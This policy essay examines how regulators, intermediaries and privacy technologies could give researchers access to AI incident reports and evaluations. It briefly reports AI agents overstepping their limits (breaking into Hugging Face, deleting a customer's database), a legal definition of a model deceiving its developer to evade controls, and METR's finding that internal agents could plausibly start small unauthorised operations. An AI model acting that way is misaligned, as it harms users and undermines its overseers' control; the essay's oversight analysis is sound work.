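California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

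The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

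An agent that deleted a customer's database would not qualify. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably have been reportable only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The required report is also brief. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it need not include transcripts or permissions. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the office holds some evaluation material as well.

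SB 53 exempts all these documents from California's Public Records Act. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law gives researchers no way to apply for access. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because the law covers so few developers and sets such a high threshold for reporting, there may be only a handful of incidents each year, or none, and the office might be unable to say much more than how many there were.

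New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and issue its own annual reports. The state's Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer security, regardless of any further protection the act gives incident reports. Like California, New York has created no application process for researchers.

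The European Union has separate duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where the incident happened. They generally have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then notifies the European Commission. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

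Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have agreed to supply much more than California requires, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days. If developers comply fully, the AI Office could hold some of the best incident records in the world.

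Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. The act does not require them to publish incident reports or an annual summary. A researcher can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules, which allow it to refuse in order to protect commercial interests or investigations. Unlike the British exemption, these exceptions do not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, which the researcher could argue is the case. The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel could act as a kind of intermediary, but its members work for the regulator's purposes.

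### Crash reports that anyone can read

By contrast, America's road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes individual reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It has required companies to file these reports since 2021, and anyone can download them with the companies' names included.

Companies can ask NHTSA to redact three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details a researcher most needs to understand the cause. For years Tesla had its crash accounts redacted, while Waymo generally left its accounts unredacted, so outsiders could learn far more about how Waymo's cars crashed.

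NHTSA's crash files also lack the total miles driven, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from them alone. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida partly worked around this in 2024. They compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving, taken from public records, with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Self-driving cars did better in most situations but worse at dawn or dusk and when turning. The comparison can show where a system is relatively weak, but it is less reliable for judging how safe the system is overall.

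The table compares what each regime offers to outsiders.

| Regime | What companies file | Who receives it | What the public gets | Can researchers apply for the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Serious operational incidents | FCA and, for some firms, the Bank of England | Pooled findings and totals | Only with consent, or if the regulator engages them |
| California SB 53 | Short incident reports and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No |
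| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports | No set process |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities and the Commission | No required summary | Only through general access laws |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incidents, with causes under the code | AI Office | No required summary | Only through general access laws |
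| US automated vehicles | Individual crashes | NHTSA | Named reports with redactions | Anyone can download them; redacted parts need a separate request |

There is no documented case of an academic requesting, or being refused, AI incident reports from California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office. The closest British example is the FCA's answer to an unnamed requester about AI services. In the United States, *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for withheld details of crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla asked the court in 2025 to keep the details confidential, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its system performed, a comparison that safety researchers would also want to make.

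### Whether wider access would deter reporting

Companies may report less if they expect outsiders to read what they file. In the FCA's consultation, some firms feared that sensitive details could expose their weaknesses to attackers. The FCA responded by describing its security controls, including encryption and access limits. A copy held by an intermediary would give attackers another target, so these firms would have reason to ask for equally strong controls there.

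A legal duty to report weakens the argument but does not remove it, because companies can still leave important facts out of their reports. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the self-driving company Cruise filed the required crash reports without mentioning the dragging, and it later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Companies can also decide that an incident falls just below the reporting threshold, particularly where the rules depend on their own judgement.

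Disclosures that don't involve researchers can harm firms. Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure* describes a case in which the FCA gave a firm's confidential information to the tax authority without consulting the firm. British law allows such transfers to help other public bodies do their work, and *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment) Regulations* (2014) updated the list of bodies involved. The tax authority then used the information before a tribunal, which mentioned it in its published decision. The tribunal found the information irrelevant and ruled for the firm, but the firm complained of permanent damage to its reputation. A researcher bound to publish only pooled results would pose a much smaller threat.

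Firms may also fear punishment more than the risk warrants. By November 2022, none of the 113 third-party failures reported to the FCA that year had led to an enforcement investigation, although some might have led to one later.

Firms have kept reporting incidents to the FCA during the years it has released pooled counts, but its totals are too inconsistent to prove that publication does no harm. The 5,313 incidents since 2021 average almost 1,000 a year, yet the FCA had received only 401 reports by mid-November 2022. Either reporting rose sharply in other years or the counting method changed. A fair test would compare similar firms with and without wider access, and no regulator appears to have run one.

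Leaving incident reports unused wastes information they could provide. The FCA has thousands of incident reports but cannot say how many involve AI. The Federal Reserve's loss data, by contrast, supported findings that public sources could not have matched, under conditions that kept individual banks anonymous. Wei and Heim treat what happens to a report after it arrives as a separate design choice, alongside who must report and what they must report.

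For compulsory reports, the case for letting a vetted intermediary read the full files seems stronger than the case against, provided the intermediary releases only pooled results. This need not weaken the confidentiality companies already have. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the FCA, already does something similar for individual cases. In one decision, she read the confidential material herself and upheld the FCA's refusal to release it, so the complainant got an independent check without seeing the file (Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, 2026).

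Near misses need more caution, because companies that aren't required to report them can stop doing so. A regulator could start with the protection that section 348 already gives to volunteered information, and promise in writing not to share the reports with its enforcement staff or other public bodies. Without that promise, a developer's lawyers could cite the tax case as a reason not to report.

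## Researcher access to online platforms' data

In April 2018, Facebook agreed to let independent researchers study confidential data on how people read and shared links, through an intermediary called Social Science One. The agreement came shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold data on Facebook users to a political consultancy. Academics, Facebook and European lawmakers have tried several forms of access since then, and together these efforts are the longest trial of mediated access to a technology company's confidential records.

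### How Social Science One worked

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One because researchers need two things that companies refuse to give to the same person: full access to the company's data and internal knowledge, and freedom to publish without its approval. Employees and consultants get the access, while outside academics keep the freedom to publish. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) proposed dividing the two between separate groups.

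Senior academics on a commission would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook and give up the right to publish from that material without approval. They would identify questions that researchers could answer with the data and invite other academics to apply. Those selected would receive only the data for their project, but could publish whatever they found. Eight charitable foundations, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, paid for the research, so Facebook could not influence it through funding.

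Facebook agreed the general topic and chose the co-chairs jointly with the foundations, and it could step in if a project threatened users' privacy, trade secrets or a current lawsuit. It had no say in which researchers got access. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to tell the public and did not need the company's permission.

That duty was the commission's main sanction, and the co-chairs later used it. They had expected the data to take about two months. In April 2019, a year after the announcement, Social Science One approved more than sixty researchers, who could use Facebook's tools for studying public posts and political advertisements but not the main dataset. Poynter (2019) reported that the funders then threatened to leave unless Facebook delivered the data by 30 September. That month Facebook released a reduced version. According to Social Science One, it covered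 about 32 million links but showed only how often people had shared them publicly. In December the co-chairs and their European advisers protested in a statement published by the Social Science Research Council that this version was "extremely limited in scientific value". The full dataset arrived in February 2020.

Most of the delay came from a legal disagreement. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission stopped researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, but acknowledged that Facebook was the one that had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica. They had thought that aggregating the data by link, vetting the researchers and auditing their work would protect users well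 enough. After more than a year of discussion, they agreed to use differential privacy because Facebook's lawyers would accept it.

An AI developer's lawyers would probably raise the same kind of objection to sharing an agent's logs that contain customers' emails. Social Science One recruited researchers before settling this question, and some of them waited most of a year for data.

### Noise, a cutoff and the missing users

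The full dataset summarised 38 million links that people had shared publicly at least about 100 times. Facebook (2020) included counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by age, gender, country and month. It added random noise to these counts so that nobody could tell, for example, whether a particular person had clicked on a particular link.

For the five AI developers discussed earlier, this would be like hiding a single incident, which takes far less noise than hiding a whole company. The noise hardly changed the count for a link with millions of views, but it could exceed the true count for a link that few people in some age group had seen. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* warns researchers to expect negative numbers of views. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.) Researchers who ignore the noise can get an effect that is too small, too large or in the wrong direction. *Statistically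 Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) provides corrections for averages and standard regressions, but the corrected estimates have wider margins of error.

In at least one case, the cutoff of 100 shares distorted results more than the noise did. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, compared the dataset with a representative sample of internet users. Fake news received 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 in the sample, but 10% in the dataset. People are more likely to publicly share a fake news link they see than other links, so fake news passed the cutoff more often. Applying the same cutoff to the sample raised its figure from 2.5% to 7%.

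An intermediary for AI incidents could introduce a similar bias through a seemingly harmless rule. If it released only types of failure reported by at least three developers, failures in widely used products such as coding agents would easily meet that threshold, while failures in a specialised medical product might never appear. Readers would then overestimate the share of failures that involve coding.

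The remaining gap between 7% and 10% came from missing users. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that its American data left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for roughly two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). The missing users clicked on fake news less than the rest, so when Facebook restored them, the dataset's figure fell to 7% and matched the sample with the cutoff applied. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was an accident.

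Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that summer. The commission had missed it despite having the right to look inside Facebook. Because Facebook had prepared the data, a second source was needed to discover that half the users were missing. Few such sources exist for AI incidents, but an intermediary could compare a developer's total number of agent runs with its billing records, or ask some large customers for their own counts.

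Despite these problems, researchers learned things from the dataset that they could not have learned from public posts. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They left out less popular sites partly because the noise would have been too large relative to those sites' numbers. Engagement with news rose from 2018 and fell from 2020, and each change came at about the time of a major update to Facebook's news feed. In both periods, liberals and conservatives engaged with increasingly different news, and the average quality of that news fell.

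The pooled data could not show why the trends changed. A small group of very active users might have driven them, and the second change coincided with the start of the pandemic. Facebook had also disclosed little about the second update. A pooled series of AI incidents would have the same problem if developers did not say when they had changed their models or permission checks. Release dates are much less sensitive than incident files, so an intermediary could ask for the dates at the outset.

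### The 2020 election studies

Experiments are better at showing causes, but to run them researchers needed Facebook to change what people saw. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead a second project, on the 2020 US election. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics. Users who had agreed to take part saw an altered version of Facebook or Instagram for some weeks, and the research organisation NORC surveyed them before and after.

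Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta employees kept the raw data and ran the analyses. The academics could read the code and watch the analyses over a shared screen, and they made the final decisions on methods and on how the papers interpreted the results. Social Science One had instead given researchers altered data to analyse themselves.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Showing posts in chronological order instead of the usual feed made people use the platforms less and see more political content from untrustworthy sources. Neither that change nor removing reshared posts measurably reduced polarisation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later studied election advertising in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

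The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". He gave some examples in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

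One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and understood Meta to have said no. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have had network data, since another team was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But outsiders cannot ask precise questions about records they don't know exist, and former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would be unlikely to volunteer anything more.

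Meta's staff also suggested finishing the experiments first. They told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. The suggestion was reasonable because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, but the first headlines were largely favourable to Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms did not alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to how he described the findings, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

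The company could also affect the results without touching the analysis. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its feed around the election, while the feed experiment was under way. The experiment therefore compared the time-ordered feed with an unusual version of the normal one. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. He proposes that regulators require the companies to measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce results faster, but it would return the measuring to the companies, which have the most to lose from the findings.

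### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European Union law requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to internal data, so this access no longer depends on the companies' permission. The requirement, in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, applies to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, or how well the companies' countermeasures work.

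Researchers are vetted by the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the platform has its European base. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, that the project needs this particular data, and that they will publish the results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the request to the platform in its own name rather than the researchers'.

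The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator decides within a further 15 days. Meta could refuse the election researchers on broader grounds, and it decided for itself whether those grounds applied.

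Detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. This would have helped the team that never learned which network data it could request. The rules give the coordinator up to 80 working days to reach its first decision, so some of the earliest applications may not have reached a platform until early 2026. By October 2026, teams had had less than a year to get approval, obtain and analyse the data, and pass peer review, so it is too soon to judge Article 40 by published findings.

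Enforcement has so far produced clearer results on a separate duty in the same article, which covers data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making such access too hard. Companies that resist handing over public posts are likely to contest requests for internal records more strongly.

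Article 40 covers AI only where an AI system is part of a designated service. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. Designation would let researchers request data on the risks of that function, but not on a coding agent that deletes a company's database or on the tests a developer runs before release.

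### Ofcom's three options

Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, had a legal duty to study the problem, and its report *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) sets out three options for the government.

| Option | Who manages access | Benefits, according to Ofcom | Drawbacks, according to Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify existing law | Researchers collect public data, or data that users donate | Both sides know what the law allows; perhaps more data on individuals | Researchers bear the cost and technical work; little new access to non-public data |
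| Create duties, with a backstop regulator | Services vet researchers and supply the data | A formal route with less legal risk; limited administrative cost; timely access | Technical investment; researchers cannot shape the data; weaker handling of disputes |
| Set up an independent intermediary | A third party vets researchers and mediates | Controlled access to private and sensitive data; more varied research; less burden on services | High cost and complexity; needs scarce expertise; may require a new body |

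The third option has three versions. In the first, the intermediary vets researchers, who then use a standard set of data that the services provide. In the second, researchers request particular data and the intermediary negotiates with the service, much as a coordinator does under Article 40. In the third, the intermediary runs the access system and may hold the data.

For AI incident records, the second version, negotiated access, looks the most useful. A standard set of data suits questions that many researchers share, but incident files vary, and a researcher studying deletions needs different fields from one studying leaks. A central store would be convenient but would give attackers and litigants a single target. However, negotiation is slow, and Levi and Rajala (2020) doubted in *Alternatives to Social Science One* that a mediator between firms and academics was appropriate for every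 kind of data. Yearly counts of agent runs, for instance, hardly need a mediator.

Ofcom concluded that no single model would meet every need and that the government could combine different models. The government's main step has been the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law three weeks before Ofcom's report and lets ministers create a framework for access to online safety information. The Act does not require them to do so, and researchers gain no access under it until ministers make the regulations. Even then, the power would cover only services regulated for online safety, which would exclude most records of AI agents used in businesses.

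### AI usage data and closed models

Two reports in 2024 tried to apply this experience to AI. Nicholas's report for the Center for Democracy & Technology considered three ways researchers could learn how people use AI systems: users could donate their conversations, companies could publish transparency reports, or researchers could get access to the logs. Donation bypasses the company, but donors are unlikely to be typical users and will probably leave out embarrassing conversations. Access to logs would give the fullest picture but carries the greatest risk to privacy.

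*External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models* (2024), written by Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen for Mozilla, covers access to the models themselves. Outside researchers mostly use the same paid interface as customers, and a developer can alter or withdraw a model before anyone has repeated a study. Harrington and Vermeulen called for cheaper and more capable access for research, and for legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. Such access lets outsiders run their own tests, but it doesn't show them the failures a developer has already recorded.

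Developers have since published some usage data. Anthropic began releasing pooled figures on how people use its Claude models for work in February 2025. That September, OpenAI staff and a Harvard economist published a study based on more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which software classified so that no researcher had to read them. Both companies showed that pooled usage data can be released without exposing users. But they also chose the questions and categories, as Meta largely did in 2020, and an outsider who suspected that half the data was missing would have no other records to check it against.

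The platforms' methods for protecting users' privacy transfer best to usage data, because the largest chatbots, like Facebook, have hundreds of millions of users, which makes it harder to identify any one of them. Those methods were not meant to conceal that the data came from Facebook, so they would not help five developers that each want anonymity for their incident totals.

The election studies used random assignment, which incident records cannot provide. A developer could randomly give some consenting customers an agent that asks before deleting files and others an agent that does not, then compare the losses. This would show whether asking first reduces losses far more convincingly than comparing different companies' products. Before starting, the outside researchers would need a written right to see a list of the available data, to set the order of publication, and to learn of any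 change to the model during the trial, guarantees that the academics who worked with Meta did not have.

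## Computing answers without handing over the records

In the 2020 election studies, Meta's employees ran the analyses because the academics could not access the raw data. Software can do part of that work. A company can run a researcher's code on its own servers. Several parties can load their data into a protected chip that none of them can look inside. Companies can also split their figures into random pieces that reveal a total only when added together.

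### Running approved code on the company's servers

In remote execution, the researcher writes an analysis without seeing the records, and the company runs it on them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at the French video platform Dailymotion. The trial used software from OpenMined, a non-profit, and was part of a programme run by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online.

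Dailymotion put data on its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server. It gave the outside researchers mock data for developing their code. They then submitted the code and explained that they wanted to test whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that because the researchers never saw the data, the project did not need an extensive legal review. OpenMined says LinkedIn and Reddit have also used its tools to give outsiders access.

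For the study of accidental deletions, each AI developer could run the same program on its agents' logs. This would be better than asking each company for its own count, because the program would apply one definition of an accidental deletion everywhere. But a researcher working with mock data can't see the defects in the real data. If a tenth of the real sessions had no record of the agent's permissions, the program might skip them without the researcher noticing.

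The researcher has to trust the company to load the right data and run the code unchanged, and the company has to trust its reviewers to notice code that would copy individual records into the results. The company can also refuse any question. OpenMined's system had given data owners that right in every deployment when Beers and Toner wrote. A developer could refuse to let researchers compare how often AI agents delete files if it suspected that its own did so more than its rivals'. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop, and cite a proposed American law that would make social media companies supply data for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

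### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. It can show outsiders which program it is running, so they don't have to take the company's word for it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

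The check on the program is called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints. Before sending any data, each participant checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and checks that the fingerprints match the software it agreed to. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, participants can work out the expected fingerprints themselves.

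Five developers could use an enclave to add up their incident counts. They would agree on a short program that prints the total, deletes the individual counts and shuts down. Each developer would check the program's fingerprint before sending its count.

They would still have to trust the program, which might contain a mistake, and the chip's manufacturer, whose certificates are worthless if its keys leak. They would also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company would not collude against them. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them to check the fingerprint.

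Mistakes in the surrounding system can defeat the protection even when the chip works. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them high severity. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to make the enclave load harmful code, and the fingerprint would still have looked correct.

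### Adding up counts that nobody sees

Adding up the five developers' incidents without revealing their separate counts is an example of secure multiparty computation. Trask and colleagues use an enclave for this, but mathematical methods can also do it without a special chip. One of them, secret sharing, is simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose developers P, Q and R had 7, 12 and 5 accidental deletions and want to know only the total. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum, so 107 becomes 7. P picks 31 and 58 at random, then chooses 18 so that the three numbers add up to 107. It keeps 31, sends 58 to Q and sends 18 to R. Q and R split their counts the same way.

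| | Held by P | Held by Q | Held by R | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's count | 31 | 58 | 18 | 7 |
| Q's count | 44 | 20 | 48 | 12 |
| R's count | 90 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Column sum | 65 | 81 | 78 | 24 |

Each developer adds up the numbers in its own column and announces only the last two digits of the sum. P, for example, gets 165 and announces 65. The three announced figures add up to 224, and the last two digits of that sum give the true total, 24.

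Q has seen one piece of P's count, the 58. That piece fits every count from 0 to 99 equally well, because P's other two pieces could be anything. Q learns only the total from the announced sums.

The modulus must be larger than any possible total, since a true total of 124 would also come out as 24. To get a rate, the developers could repeat the procedure for their numbers of agent runs, using a much larger modulus, and divide the first total by the second.

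Q and R could pool their pieces to reconstruct P's count, but they could also get it by subtracting their own counts from the total of 24. Collusion matters more when there are more developers, because anyone who holds all the pieces of a count can read it. The developers could instead send the pieces to three separate bodies, such as a university, an auditor and a professional body, which would all have to collude to recover any developer's count. Together, the three bodies would pool the counts as an intermediary would, but none of them would hold a readable record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

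Companies also combine the two technologies. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that uses enclaves together with a cryptographic protocol for adding up data. The system is for developers who want to know how well AI features work on users' own devices without collecting those users' information.

### When the evaluator has secrets too

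Evaluations are harder to arrange than incident counts because both sides have something to hide. The developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it needs to learn from the evaluator, with P_E and R_E the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

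P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator may need the model's weights to study how it produces an answer. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits, but that could reveal the evaluator's questions.

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, even by accident, the model's score may rise without any improvement in its abilities. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

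Evaluators usually test a private model through an online interface that its developer runs, so the developer can read every question. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no record, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise was kept. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, for example, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

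Evaluations can miss problems when evaluators keep their methods secret from the developer. After the organisation now called METR did an early evaluation of one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information about the model instead. Evaluators would sometimes waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may justify that.

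Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material. This arrangement needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. An enclave may be easier for them to accept because no outside person sees the model.

### The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the idea in 2024, using public material instead of secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

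The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a program and run it. It tested secrecy less well, because neither side had anything to lose and the evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used real confidential material. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, designed to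 draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In the AILuminate evaluation, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not report the scores or the financial cost. They put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and did not measure it.

The secrecy also had gaps, which they disclose. Under their design, each side can hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google's software relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that some of the code did not undergo this check. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system.

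More seriously, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and the cloud on which the enclave ran, so AVERI had to place a lot of trust in the company it was hiding its prompts from. The 2024 trial was better because Microsoft and Nvidia did the verification, and neither owned the model or the test. An evaluator with highly sensitive questions should probably insist on a similar separation.

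Larger models will be harder to test this way because they need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model.

### What these methods leave open

Even if the inputs are hidden, publishing a total can expose information about them, because contributors can subtract their own counts from it. An enclave's program could apply the p% rule before releasing a total, but participants who inspected the program would learn *p*, which statistical offices keep secret.

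None of the three methods can show that a company entered all its incidents. If R had entered 0 instead of 5, the total would have been 19 and its pieces would have looked just as random. Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the program received every record. Secrecy also makes omissions harder to find, because outsiders can't look through the records for gaps. A comparison with other data exposed Facebook's missing users.

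Companies could make tampering easier to detect by giving an intermediary a fingerprint of their logs each day. If a company later deleted an incident, the logs would no longer match that day's fingerprint. This would not help detect incidents that the company never logged. To find those, someone has to examine how the company records failures, perhaps by working inside it as embedded evaluators do.

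In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors depend more on information that the company supplies at the lower levels, and they could rule out significant deception only at the highest. A pooled incident total from an enclave would, like a lower-level audit, depend on what the companies supply, however strong the enclave's encryption.

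Shared definitions matter more when nobody can read the files. An intermediary that can read them might notice that two developers had counted different kinds of event, but one that holds only random pieces could not. Remote execution handles this problem best, provided every company's logs contain the details the definition depends on.

Beers and Toner conclude that owners of AI models can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That seems right for a narrow question about data a company already holds, as with Dailymotion, but too strong for tests of the largest models. The technology also does not address a company's fear that the answer itself will embarrass it or help someone sue. Beers and Toner's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early supporter of OpenMined's software, according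 to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree priorities for AI safety research. They recognised that the secure auditing systems in place fall short of what is possible. The remaining tasks they listed were deciding how much access each kind of evaluation needs and engineering efficient systems. Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, were now the main bottleneck.

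## Outside evaluators inside AI developers

An evaluator working inside a company can look for records that the company left out, which no enclave allows. During 2026 the largest AI developers let staff from a few outside organisations read internal documents, test unreleased models and question employees. Outside testing of unreleased models is older, and OpenAI says it has supported it since GPT-4. But testers who have access only to the model learn how it behaves in their own scenarios, not what happened when the developer's staff used it. The newer arrangements cover some of that history. Everyone else learns only what the evaluators publish, so the evaluators act as intermediaries, though their main purpose is to judge the companies' risks rather than to supply other researchers with data.

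### METR's report on four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how the pace of progress was changing.

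METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. It then wrote one public report about all four. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust.

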